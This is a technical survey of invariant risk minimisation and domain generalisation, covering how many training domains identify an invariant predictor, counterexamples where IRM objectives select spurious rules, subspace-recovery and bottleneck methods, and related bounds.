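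The bound is the sum of five quantities: a weighted average of the training domains' risks, the distance from the new domain to a reference set built around the training domains, the largest distance between two training domains, the model's reliance on features from the second group, and any difference between domains in how the same features are labelled. Training on more varied domains enlarges the reference set, while learning invariant features reduces the distance between training domains. Both strategies can therefore lower the bound, and Wang, Bai and colleagues use this to argue that the two are compatible.

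This requires the features in the first group to determine the label exactly, a structural assumption that the bounds based on $Q$ do not need. The running example violates this assumption, because the label is noisy and the distribution of its cause, $X_1$, changes between domains. The bound also gives no rate at which the risk falls as $n$ grows. Several of its terms depend on the new domain, so a developer cannot compute them before seeing data from that domain.

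## How many training domains identify the invariant predictor

The bounds for randomly drawn domains tighten gradually as the number of domains $n$ grows, whereas guarantees for invariant predictors hold only once there are enough domains to rule out every spurious rule. With fewer domains, some spurious rule looks just as invariant as the right one, and no amount of extra data from those domains can rule it out. The training domains identify the invariant predictor if unlimited data from each would single it out.

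Two domains were enough in the three-equation example, but that example has only one spurious feature. A photograph of a cow has many, such as the grass, the light, the fence and the season. An early dispute about IRM was over how fast the required number of domains grows with the number of spurious features.

### One degree of freedom per domain

Arjovsky and colleagues answer this for linear problems in their Theorem 9. The label depends on hidden stable variables $Z_1$ in the same way in every domain, while other hidden variables $Z_2$ may be related to $Z_1$ and to the noise in any way at all:

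$$Y=\gamma^\top Z_1+\varepsilon,\qquad X=S(Z_1,Z_2).$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The developer sees only $X$, a list of $d$ numbers that a fixed matrix $S$ produces by mixing the two groups. Some linear map can recover $Z_1$ from $X$. The theorem does not require normal distributions or a causal graph.

A linear representation $\Phi$ of rank $r$ keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs and discards the other $d-r$ dimensions. Let $v$ be the rule that results from putting a classifier on top. The classifier is optimal in domain $e$ exactly when

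$$\Phi\,q_e=0,\qquad q_e=\mathbb E^e\big[X\,(v^\top X-Y)\big].$$

The vector $q_e$ is half the gradient of the risk in domain $e$. If it is not zero, moving the rule against it would reduce that risk, and the equation means that $\Phi$ has discarded this direction. Each training domain therefore produces one vector that $\Phi$ has to discard, but a $\Phi$ of rank $r$ can discard only a subspace of dimension $d-r$. If the vectors for a wrong rule span more than $d-r$ dimensions, no representation of rank $r$ can make the rule look invariant.

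The domains lie in **linear general position** of degree $r$ if this happens for every rule except the causal one, and if

$$n>d-r+\frac dr .$$

Theorem 9 then implies that a representation of rank $r$ gives an invariant predictor in every domain if the same classifier on top of it is optimal in all the training domains.

For one particular wrong rule, $d-r+1$ domains could be enough, since each domain can add a dimension to the span and so remove one degree of freedom. The extra $d/r$ is needed because the wrong rule has $d$ adjustable coefficients, which might be chosen to make the vectors span a smaller space. Each vector beyond the first $d-r$ imposes $r$ conditions on the coefficients. More than $d$ conditions generally cannot all be met, so solving $r(n-d+r)>d$ for $n$ gives the number of domains needed.

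The number of training domains needed falls as the rank of the representation rises. Arjovsky and colleagues find this encouraging because higher-rank representations discard less information. But a representation that leads to the causal rule has to discard the spurious features, so its rank is usually no higher than the number of stable features.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* also proves that the covariance matrices that violate general position have measure zero, so matrices picked at random would almost never violate it. Structured problems still can. The running example violates it for any number of domains that differ only in $s$. The combination $2X_1-X_2$ is uncorrelated with $Y$ in all of these domains, so a representation that keeps only this combination has zero as its optimal classifier in each one. IRM still rejects the resulting predictor because its risk is high, so general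 position is sufficient but not necessary for identifying the invariant predictor.

### How a spurious rule survives

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced this count with a simpler threshold for classification. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same probabilities in every domain. There are $d_c$ stable features and $d_s$ spurious ones:

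$$Z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2I),\qquad Z_s\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2I).$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change between domains. The developer again sees a fixed linear mixture of all the features. The optimal invariant predictor is the best classifier that uses only $Z_c$. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that this predictor solves the IRM problem if and only if $n>d_s$.

To see why a spurious rule survives below the threshold, take a weighted sum of the spurious features, $u^\top Z_s$. Its mean is $y\,u^\top\mu_e$ and its variance is $\sigma_e^2\lVert u\rVert^2$. The best classifier multiplies this sum by twice the ratio of $u^\top\mu_e$ to the variance, so the sum passes IRM's test if the ratio is the same in every domain. We can scale $u$ to make the ratio 1:

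$$u^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\lVert u\rVert^2\quad\text{for every training domain } e.$$

With two spurious features, each of these equations describes a circle through the origin. Two such circles normally cross at one other point, which corresponds to a spurious rule that looks invariant. A third circle usually does not pass through that point. In $d_s$ dimensions the circles become spheres, and up to $d_s$ of them share a point besides the origin if the means are linearly independent.

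Suppose one hospital photographs sick patients next to a ruler and another puts a coloured sticker on their pictures. Neither the ruler nor the sticker predicts illness in both hospitals, but "ruler or sticker" does. For a numerical example, take evenly split labels $y$ and three features with variance 1, one stable with mean $y$ and two spurious. The spurious features have means $2y$ and $0$ in domain A and $0$ and $2y$ in domain B, so their sum has mean $2y$ and variance 2 in both. The last column of the table is for a new domain where the spurious features have means $-2y$ and $0$.

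| Rule uses | Error in A and B | Error in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| the stable feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| the sum of the spurious features | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| both | 4.2% | 71.8% |

All three rules satisfy IRM's constraint, and the objective selects the last because its training risk is lowest.

The middle row illustrates another of their theorems. For $n\le d_s$, there is a predictor that uses *only* spurious features and satisfies the constraint. It has a lower error than the optimal invariant predictor in every training domain where the surviving direction separates the labels better than the stable features do, provided the labels are not too unbalanced. An IRM solution can therefore be far from the optimal invariant predictor. In simulations, the separation condition tended to hold until the number of domains reached roughly $d_s-d_c$.

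Now take 5 stable and 15 spurious dimensions, so $d=20$. For a representation of rank 5, Theorem 9 asks for more than $20-5+\tfrac{20}{5}=19$ domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues ask for more than 15. With only 10 domains, there is a representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and retains

$$d_s+1-n=15+1-10=6$$

spurious directions. Five of the six have mean zero in all ten domains, so the classifier gives them no weight. The sixth predicts the label, and one is enough to make the predictor fail when its relation to the label reverses.

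Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the count in Theorem 9 grows with the number of raw inputs. If the same 20 variables produced an image of 784 pixels, the formula would require 936 domains. This objection seems less serious in the linear case, because 784 pixels that are exact mixtures of 20 variables lie in a 20-dimensional subspace. A developer could find this subspace with principal component analysis and apply the theorem there. Their complaint that the theorem does not connect the rank of the representation to IRM's objective is harder to answer.

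### The threshold is one domain too low

The claim that $n>d_s$ domains are enough does not quite hold. Add a domain C to the example, in which both spurious features have mean $2y$ and variance 4. There are now three domains and two spurious features. C rules out the plain sum of the spurious features, but consider the mixed feature $4Z_c+Z_{s1}+Z_{s2}$:

| Domain | Mean | Variance | Ratio | Error |
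|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $6y$ | 18 | 1/3 | 7.9% |
| C | $8y$ | 24 | 1/3 | 5.1% |

The ratio is the same everywhere, so one classifier is optimal in all three domains. Its error is well below the stable feature's 15.9% error, so the IRM solution here is not the optimal invariant predictor.

The proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues assumes a condition on the variances that they describe as mild, but exactly $d_s+1$ domains can never meet it. A spurious rule that also uses the stable features has one more degree of freedom, which takes one more domain to remove. With $d_s+2$ domains, a spurious rule can remain only by coincidence. For 15 spurious dimensions, the safe number is therefore 17 instead of 16, and the requirement still grows linearly with the number of spurious features.

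Rosenfeld and colleagues' own experiment had 3 stable and 6 spurious dimensions. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using the stable features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their relation to the label held. Over five runs, IRM behaved like ERM with up to six domains and came much closer to the optimal invariant predictor with seven or more. It occasionally succeeded with six, and they suggest this is because the spurious solution is then a single point, which an optimiser may fail to find. The same difficulty may explain the good results with seven.

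### Why two domains are sometimes enough

Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic because two domains often sufficed in practice. Their synthetic experiment with ten causes and ten effects used three domains, although the theorem would require more than 12 at rank 10.

An extension of the running example shows how this can happen. Replace the single effect by ten, each equal to $Y$ plus its own noise of variance 1. Let a rule put weight $a$ on $X_1$ and weights $b_1,\dots,b_{10}$ on the effects, and write $B$ for the sum of these ten weights. The condition for passing IRM's test becomes

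$$\sum_{j=1}^{10}b_j^2=s\,\big[(a+B)(1-a-B)+B(1-B)\big].$$

If the equation holds at both $s=10$ and $s=20$, both sides must be zero, as with a single effect. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so two domains are enough to rule out all ten effects, and would be enough for a thousand.

The extended example differs from the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues in how the spurious features vary. In the example, one number changes between domains and the equations for the effects stay the same, whereas their model gives each spurious feature a separate mean in each domain, so there are many more ways for changes to cancel. Which is closer to how photographs vary is an empirical question that neither theorem helps to answer. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) lists "sufficient and diverse domains" as a condition for invariant prediction to generalise, which seems a fair description,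 though it doesn't specify how many domains are sufficient.

(All of this concerns linear mixtures. For nonlinear ones, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that counting degrees of freedom no longer works. The question is also different from that of Dwork and colleagues, whose guarantee does not require the model to find the invariant features.)

### Methods that need fewer domains

The lower bound of Rosenfeld and colleagues applies to IRM and similar objectives, so other methods might do better on the same data. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proposes two methods that look for the stable features directly.

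ISR-Mean, the simpler method, averages the inputs of all positive examples in each domain. The stable features contribute the same amount to every average, so any difference between the averages comes from the spurious features. ISR-Mean keeps only the directions in which the averages do not differ and trains an ordinary classifier on them by ERM. In the example with domains A, B and C, the averages of the three features are $(1,2,0)$, $(1,0,2)$ and $(1,2,2)$. They differ only in the last two positions, so ISR-Mean finds the stable feature from the same three domains on which IRM fails.

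Comparing domain averages generally requires $d_s+1$ domains to rule out $d_s$ spurious dimensions, the same number as IRM. This is because $n$ averages have at most $n-1$ independent differences. With 10 domains and 20 dimensions, 15 of them spurious, there are nine differences, so 11 directions look stable and six of those are spurious.

Their other method, ISR-Cov, needs only two domains, however many spurious features there are. It compares the covariance matrices of the positive examples. If $M$ is the matrix that mixes the spurious features into the inputs, the difference between the two domains is

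$$(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,MM^\top,$$

which reveals all the spurious directions at once. This requires $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ to differ. It also depends heavily on the assumption that a single number scales the noise in every spurious feature. If the noise changed in only half of them, the method would mistake the other half for stable features.

Both methods avoid IRM's difficult optimisation because their main step is a standard matrix decomposition. But the developer has to supply the number of stable dimensions, and the stable features must keep the same mean (for ISR-Mean) or covariance (for ISR-Cov) given the label. The second requirement, which IRM does not have, favours the effect $X_2$ over the cause in the three-equation example.

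Wang and colleagues also applied the methods to features from trained neural networks. On a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds, ISR-Mean raised an ERM network's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 76.1%, and ISR-Cov raised it to 82.5%. A network already trained to do well on its worst combination started at 90.8%, and the methods barely changed that. The test pictures had the same kinds of background as the training pictures, so these results are evidence more about a changed mix of known domains than about unseen ones.

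Having more classes can reduce the number of domains needed. In the two-class model, the average of the negative examples is the mirror image of the positive average, so it adds no information. With $k$ classes whose averages move separately, each domain supplies $k$ useful averages. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that about $d_s/k+1$ domains are then enough, where $d_s$ is the number of spurious dimensions. For example, ten classes and 15 spurious dimensions require three domains.

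Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, take a middle course. They drop the assumption that one number scales all the spurious noise, and let the covariance matrix of the spurious features be almost anything, as long as each domain adds an independent random perturbation to it. Their algorithm divides the training domains into groups and handles one group per round:

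1. Find the largest set of directions in which the covariance of the inputs, given the label, is the same in every domain of the group.
2. Discard all other directions.
3. Repeat with the next group, until only as many directions remain as there are stable features.

A spurious direction may match across one group by accident but is unlikely to match again in a fresh group with new perturbations. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious directions and, with high probability, none of the stable ones. Fifteen spurious directions would fall to about seven, three, one and then none. The number of rounds therefore grows like $\log d_s$, and so does the number of domains, apart from smaller factors. The theorem doesn't give the constants, so we can't say how many domains 15 spurious dimensions would require.

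Chen and colleagues prove that even with the random perturbations, a spurious rule passes IRM's test when $n\le d_s$. The perturbations turn the spheres into ellipsoids, which still meet at the origin. By a result from topology, such surfaces normally meet in an even number of points, so there must be at least one more. Chen and colleagues also prove that ERM fails in a similar way when the spurious features are strong enough.

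In a simulation with 3 stable and 32 spurious dimensions, Chen and colleagues tried 3 to 15 training domains, and their algorithm had the highest test accuracy. They also mention a method that needs a constant number of domains under the same assumption, but they call it "extremely brittle" because it depends so closely on the assumed model. Needing few domains is therefore not by itself a strong reason to choose a method. ISR-Cov needs the fewest of all these methods because it assumes the most about how spurious noise behaves.

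### When identification is possible but computation is hard

Considering fewer candidate rules can also reduce the number of domains needed. IRM searches all linear mixtures of the inputs, and a mixture can be tuned until its changes cancel. Invariant causal prediction only chooses which variables to include. There are finitely many subsets, so a wrong one appears invariant only by coincidence, provided that the interventions affect the relevant variables.

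Gu and colleagues discuss an example of such a coincidence. The label $Y$ has variance 1, and its effect is $X_2\leftarrow\tfrac12Y+N_2$ in one domain and $X_2\leftarrow2Y+N_2$ in the other, with noise of variance 1. The regression coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is $0.5/1.25=0.4$ in the first domain and $2/5=0.4$ in the second, so the effect looks as invariant as the cause. Changing either multiplier slightly would make the coefficients differ. If interventions are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, this kind of failure has probability zero.

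Two domains can therefore identify the right subset of variables, but finding it may take too long. Gu and colleagues proved that this search is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a logic puzzle known to be hard, which is to decide whether some assignment of true-or-false variables satisfies all $k$ clauses in a list, where each clause involves three variables. Each clause can be satisfied in seven ways. They create one input variable for each way of satisfying each clause, plus one more, and choose the covariances in two domains so that a set of inputs is invariant exactly when it picks one way per clause and the picks don't contradict each other. An efficient method for finding invariant sets would then solve the puzzle efficiently too.

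Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one invariant set. The problem therefore remains hard even when there is at most one invariant set, so the difficulty does not come from a failure of identification. Approximation is also hard, because unless P = NP, the worst-case relative error of any efficient algorithm is at least of order $d^{-\epsilon}$ for every fixed $\epsilon>0$.

The theorem concerns variable selection in the hardest cases, so it does not contradict the efficient methods of Wang, Si and colleagues, which make stronger assumptions. Gu and colleagues avoid these hard cases by assuming that the causal parents of the label are uncorrelated with one another in every domain. A developer can then test each variable separately with $d$ regressions instead of trying all $2^d$ subsets.

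They use this to build a regression that penalises a variable more heavily the more its coefficient changes between domains. With no penalty, it is ordinary pooled least squares, and with a large enough penalty it gives the causal rule. Intermediate penalties keep some of the predictive power of spurious features. A more general version tests small groups of variables together, and larger groups allow weaker assumptions but require more computation.

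## Whether minimising the objective finds the invariant predictor

Even when the training domains are enough to identify the invariant predictor, training may return a different model. One reason is that IRMv1's rescaling check is weaker than IRM's full definition, so a model might pass the check and still rely on spurious features.

### A counterexample with two bits

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that it can, using a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input $X_1$ stands for the digit's shape and has the wrong sign with probability $\alpha=0.1$ in every domain. The input $X_2$ stands for the colour and has the wrong sign with probability $\beta$, which is 0.2 in one training domain and 0.25 in the other. In the new domain $\beta$ is 0.9, so the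 colour usually points to the wrong label.

The next table compares four rules, using half the squared error as the loss. "Scalar IRM" is IRM with a classifier that can only multiply its input by a number. IRMv1 approaches scalar IRM as its penalty weight $\lambda$ grows. Reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the sign of the prediction.

| Rule | Prediction at $X_1=1,X_2=1$ | Prediction at $X_1=1,X_2=-1$ | Loss at $\beta=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.25$ | Loss at $\beta=0.9$ |
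|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM, full definition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Scalar IRM relies on colour more than ERM does, and has a higher loss in the new domain. (The paper gives 0.28 for ERM in that domain, but its own predictions imply 0.30.)

The scalar rule passes the check because two errors cancel. When both bits are 1, the average label is 0.946 in the first training domain and 0.929 in the second, so the prediction of 0.956 is too high in both. When $X_1=1$ and $X_2=-1$, the averages are 0.385 and 0.5, so the prediction of 0.294 is too low in both. Scaling every prediction up or down would improve one case and worsen the other by the same amount. A classifier that could be any function could correct the two values separately, and the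 best corrections differ between the domains, so the rule fails the full definition.

To find every such rule, write $f=w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b=1-2\beta$. The scalar check becomes

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b\,w_2 .$$

Only $b$ changes between domains, so the terms with $b$ and those without it have to balance separately. One family of solutions has $w_2=0$, which gives the constant 0 and the correct rule $w_1=a$. The others are

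$$w_1=\frac1{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac1{4a^2}} .$$

Bottou contributed this derivation. At $a=0.8$ the weights are 0.625 and $\pm0.331$. The extra solutions exist only if $a^2>\tfrac12$, so the shape must mispredict the label less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST it does so 25% of the time, so that experiment could not have exposed the problem.

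More training domains would not help either. The extra solutions do not depend on $b$, so they pass the scalar check in every domain of this kind, and the one with a positive colour weight has a lower training loss than the correct rule as long as $\beta$ averages less than about 0.29. The full definition needs only two domains to identify the correct rule, so the failure comes from the scalar check. Increasing $\lambda$ makes the solution worse, because it moves the colour weight from ERM's 0.25 towards 0.33.

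This harms the model's confidence but not its accuracy. Apart from the constant 0, every rule in the table predicts the label that $X_1$ suggests and is right 90% of the time in all three domains. In the extra solutions, $w_1$ exceeds $w_2$ for any $a$ below 1, so with squared error the colour never changes the predicted label. The harm therefore matters more to someone who acts on the stated probabilities than to someone who needs only a label. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with logistic loss when the shape is wrong less than 7.7% of the time.

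They also trained neural networks on Colored MNIST images, using 100 random training settings for each method. With the original 25% label noise, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With 10% noise, the two methods had about the same test loss, although IRMv1 should have done worse based on the exact solutions. This predicted failure was easier to see in networks that processed colour separately from shape, particularly when colour was the stable feature.

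Sampling error from finite data can also prevent the objective from finding the invariant predictor. With 25% label noise and three domains at $\beta=0.1$, 0.2 and 0.3, scalar IRM finds the correct rule. When Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error, the solution became the constant 0. IRMv1 tolerates such errors at moderate values of $\lambda$, but its solution jumps to the constant at large ones. A developer therefore has to choose a $\lambda$ large enough to avoid the ERM solution but small enough to avoid the constant, and there is no established way to do so from the training domains.

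### Several invariant predictors

The full definition can also lead to a poor choice if more than one predictor is invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. $X_1$ takes them equally often in every domain, while $X_2$ is 0 with probability $\tfrac13+2\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$ and differs between domains. The average label is always $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone, and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Given both inputs it depends on $\theta$, so an invariant predictor can use either of them but not both. The losses are

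$$R^e(0.3X_1)=0.47,\qquad R^e(0.3X_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta .$$

If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, IRM selects $X_2$. As $\theta$ approaches $\tfrac13$ in a new domain, $X_2$ is almost always 0 and the loss rises to 0.50, no better than always predicting 0. The whole distribution of the label given $X_2$ is the same in every domain, but the risk still changes because the uninformative value becomes more common. So invariance alone doesn't make the training risk a reliable way to choose between invariant predictors. (The differences are small here, since even the better predictor improves on the constant by only 0.03.)

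Requiring the joint distribution of features and label to be the same in every domain would select $X_1$. But no representation could meet this requirement if label proportions changed between domains, so Kamath and colleagues consider it too strict for general use.

The example fits a causal model in which $X_1$ causes the label and $X_2$ is an effect whose equation changes in exactly the way that hides the change. It fits equally well if $X_1$ and $X_2$ swap roles. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) gives conditions that exclude such coincidences when the candidates are sets of observed variables. The label's equation and noise must stay fixed. For any set that contains a direct or indirect effect of the label, or that omits a cause, the label's distribution given the set must differ between at least two training domains. The invariant sets are then exactly those that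 contain all the causal parents and no effects.

Several sets can still pass, but with unlimited data the choice between them doesn't matter, because the extra variables add nothing to the prediction once the causes are known. With limited data, it is hard to tell which sets pass. In Patel's experiments, two natural designs for the statistical test rejected truly invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

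All this assumes that invariance in the training domains carries over to new ones, which Toyota and Fukumizu also had to assume. Kamath and colleagues prove it for problems where the inputs and labels take finitely many values and their probabilities are analytic functions of a parameter, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. In such problems, almost any two domains have the same invariant predictors as the whole family. For the scalar version, the proof requires a continuous range of training domains.

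Continuity alone is not enough. In one counterexample, only the colour's reliability changes over the first quarter of the parameter's range, and only the shape's reliability changes after that. Even infinitely many training domains from the first quarter would not reveal that the shape's reliability changes later.

### A model that reverts to ERM outside the training data

In a linear model, the training domains only have to determine a fixed number of coefficients, but a neural network can follow one rule on inputs like those in training and another everywhere else. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this freedom in their theorem on nonlinear models. As in their linear model, the stable and spurious features are normally distributed around means that depend on the label, but the input can now be any function of the features that lets one recover them from the input.

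For $d_s$ spurious features with variance 1, their construction works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon d_s}$ around the spurious features' mean for each label in each training domain, with $\varepsilon>1$.
2. If an example's spurious features fall inside any ball, pass only its stable features to the classifier.
3. If they fall outside all the balls, pass on every feature.
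4. Use ERM's weights for whatever the classifier receives.

Inside the balls this model is the optimal invariant predictor, and outside them it is ERM. The share of training examples outside is at most

$$p_\varepsilon=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{d_s}{8}\min\big(\varepsilon-1,\,(\varepsilon-1)^2\big)\Big).$$

For 100 spurious dimensions and $\varepsilon=2$, this is $e^{-12.5}$, or about 4 in a million. In 100 dimensions nearly every example lies at a distance of about 10 from its mean, and the balls have a radius of about 14. (A sharper inequality puts the share below one in four million, so a large dataset may well contain no such example.)

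IRM's penalty on this model is at most of order $p_\varepsilon^2$, apart from factors that depend on the dimension and the means. If ERM's rule predicts better on the exceptional examples, as Rosenfeld and colleagues expect, using it there lowers the training risk by an amount of order $p_\varepsilon$. When $p_\varepsilon$ is tiny, this reduction is larger than the weighted penalty unless $\lambda$ is enormous, so the model can have a lower objective value than the truly invariant one. It would generally still violate the exact constraint.

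With ten training domains, if a new domain's mean is at a distance of 20 from the centre of every ball, fewer than one in ten million of its examples falls inside a ball, so the model behaves like ERM on almost every example. If the spurious features also point to the wrong label strongly enough to outweigh the stable ones, the model's error rate exceeds $0.975-q$, where $q$ bounds the share of examples inside the balls. This part of the theorem assumes that ERM's rule for the spurious features works reasonably well in each training domain.

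A reversal does not cause this failure if the new domain is the exact mirror image of a training domain. The new examples then fall inside that training domain's balls with the labels swapped, and the model correctly ignores the spurious features. The theorem therefore also requires the reversed mean to be far from all the training means and their mirror images.

The theorem proves that a nearly optimal solution with this flaw exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. A network would have to learn the boundaries of balls in 100 dimensions from almost no examples outside them, which seems unlikely. It is more plausible that a network would learn a less exact version of the flaw, since the training data barely constrains how it treats inputs far from that data.

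The same construction works against V-REx, because the variance of the error rates across training domains is at most $p_\varepsilon^2/4$. It would also work against most other methods that evaluate a flexible model only on its training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting. That is fair as a statement about guarantees. But the truly invariant predictor is also nearly optimal, and the theorem does not show whether training would reach it or the constructed predictor.

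In a linear experiment, training was unstable and often collapsed to ERM's solution without careful tuning of $\lambda$ and the learning rate.

### Adding an information bottleneck

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a failure that occurs when the stable features contain everything the input reveals about the label. They argue that most datasets labelled by people meet this condition, because someone labelling a cow looks at the cow, and the background gives no further information about the label once the cow's shape is known. In the two-bit example, by contrast, colour gives some information about the label beyond what shape provides.

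Suppose the label equals a bit $X_1$, and another bit $X_2$ agrees with it 90% of the time. A classifier that answers 1 when $X_1+0.5X_2$ exceeds 0.75 makes no errors for any values of the two bits, so it passes IRM's test in any number of training domains if the loss counts only errors. The classifier fails when a new domain contains a value such as $X_2=10$, because it then answers 1 whatever the label is.

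The proposed repair adds an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the label. Among the invariant predictors whose average risk is below a chosen threshold, it selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy. Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ together have an entropy of 1.47 bits, and each alone has 1 bit. $X_2$ alone errs 10% of the time, so the method selects $X_1$ alone.

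The invariance constraint is still needed alongside the bottleneck. If the label depends on whether two stable bits differ, and a single spurious bit predicts the label better in training, then the spurious bit has lower entropy and lower risk than the two stable bits. Only the invariance constraint can rule out the spurious bit, because that bit's reliability changes between domains.

Ahuja and colleagues prove the following for linear models:

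| Method | Classification, stable features fully informative | Regression, stable features partly informative |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | fails | fails |
| IRM | fails | succeeds |
| ERM with bottleneck | succeeds | fails |
| IRM with bottleneck | succeeds | succeeds |

The successes depend on strong assumptions. For regression, the number of training domains must exceed twice the number of input dimensions. For classification, the stable features must leave a gap between the two classes, and their values in new domains must all have occurred in training. The spurious features in the training domains must be linear functions of the stable ones plus independent noise, and the risk threshold must equal the rate of label noise.

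The restriction on new values is unavoidable when there is such a gap, because several boundaries fit the training data perfectly and a new domain could have all its examples in the region where they disagree. No algorithm can determine from the training data which boundary is right. Linear regression avoids this problem because its labels determine the slope as well as which side of a boundary an example falls on.

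Entropy is hard to optimise, so the practical version penalises the variance of the output instead:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{n}\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2+\gamma\,\text{Var}(\Phi)\Big).$$

This version does not repair the two-bit counterexample. If a rule passes the scalar check and treats the two labels symmetrically, its loss is $\tfrac12(1-v)$, where $v$ is its variance. Loss plus variance penalty is then

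$$\tfrac12+\big(\gamma-\tfrac12\big)v .$$

Averaged over the training domains, $v$ is 0 for the constant, 0.64 for the correct rule and 0.68 for the scalar rule that uses colour. Among the symmetric rules, a $\gamma$ below one half therefore selects the colour rule and a $\gamma$ above one half selects the constant. No value of $\gamma$ selects the correct rule, but the original version, with a risk threshold of 0.2, would.

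Experiments gave mixed results. In one synthetic test with fully informative features, IRM with the bottleneck had 0% error when trained on three domains but 43% when trained on six. ERM with the bottleneck had 2% error when trained on six. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a more favourable result by Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in which IRM with a bottleneck gave consistent calibration across domains.

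The bottleneck can also speed up training. In the example where $X_2$ agrees with the label 90% of the time, gradient descent on ERM eventually stops relying on $X_2$, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that by the time the variance penalty has reduced the ratio of the weight on $X_2$ to the weight on $X_1$ to 0.001, the ratio under ERM is still at least 0.09.

### Recovering the hidden causes first

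*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaces IRM's objective with a three-step method called iCaRL. The method first trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that encodes each input as a small number of hidden variables and reconstructs the input from them. It then tests which of these variables cause the label, and trains an ordinary classifier on those.

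An ordinary autoencoder may mix causes and effects in a single variable. iCaRL prevents this by letting the distribution of the hidden variables depend on the label and the domain. If these distributions vary enough and belong to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution, the network recovers the true hidden variables up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one.

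The method looks for causes by testing whether two variables become more dependent once the label is known, as two causes of the same label do. For instance, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on. The test needs at least two causes.

Lu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the resulting predictor is optimal in all domains, including unseen ones. The proof requires that the hidden variables produce the input in the same way in every domain, and that there are no unobserved common causes outside the model. The training data must also contain at least $k+1$ suitably different combinations of label and domain, where $k$ is at least twice the number of hidden variables. Ten hidden variables require at least 21 combinations, which means at least 11 domains if there are two classes, or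 three domains if there are ten.

Their first experiment used the three-equation example without label noise, so that $Y=X_1$, and passed $X_1$ and $X_2$ through a random neural network. The noise in $X_2$ had a standard deviation of 0.2 and 2 in the training domains and 100 in the test domain. The mean squared errors in the test domain were 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL. Always predicting 0 would have given an error of about 1, because $Y$ has a variance of 1. When the inputs were a linear mixture, ERM and IRM had errors of 0.00 and iCaRL had 1.01. The experiment therefore supports iCaRL's recovery of the hidden variables better than it supports its final predictor.

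### Changing the test for invariance

Other recent work changes what counts as invariant. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) notes that when the representation selects a subset of variables and the loss is squared error, IRM only requires the regression coefficients to match across domains. This may accept more sets of variables than a stricter condition would, in which case finding the causal parents takes stronger assumptions. However, invariant causal prediction, which imposes a stricter condition, rejects even the causal rule in the three-equation example.

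*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) creates artificial domains from a single real one by reweighting examples according to the model's own predictions, and penalises differences in risk between the reweighted datasets. A large penalty forces the average squared error to be the same at every predicted value. Under an orthogonality condition and some regularity conditions, the solution then approaches the causal prediction function. The method needs no domain labels, but the causal function must itself have constant error, much like the constant noise that equal-risk methods require.

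Constant error does not always distinguish the causal rule from ERM's. In the three-equation example, all variables are normally distributed, so within any one domain the error of the best regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ is independent of its prediction. ERM's rule therefore satisfies the condition there, so the penalty does not discourage using $X_2$.

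## How causal assumptions change the rate of convergence

For a typical class of models, ERM's excess risk on newly drawn domains shrinks like $1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt n$. With few domains, the second term is much larger. Li and colleagues remarked in 2022 that causal methods could give "much better convergence rates", but only for problems that satisfy assumptions about the structural equations. They did not prove such a rate, and they removed the remark from the 2024 revision of their paper. The remark is correct for some problems, although part of the gain requires no causal assumption.

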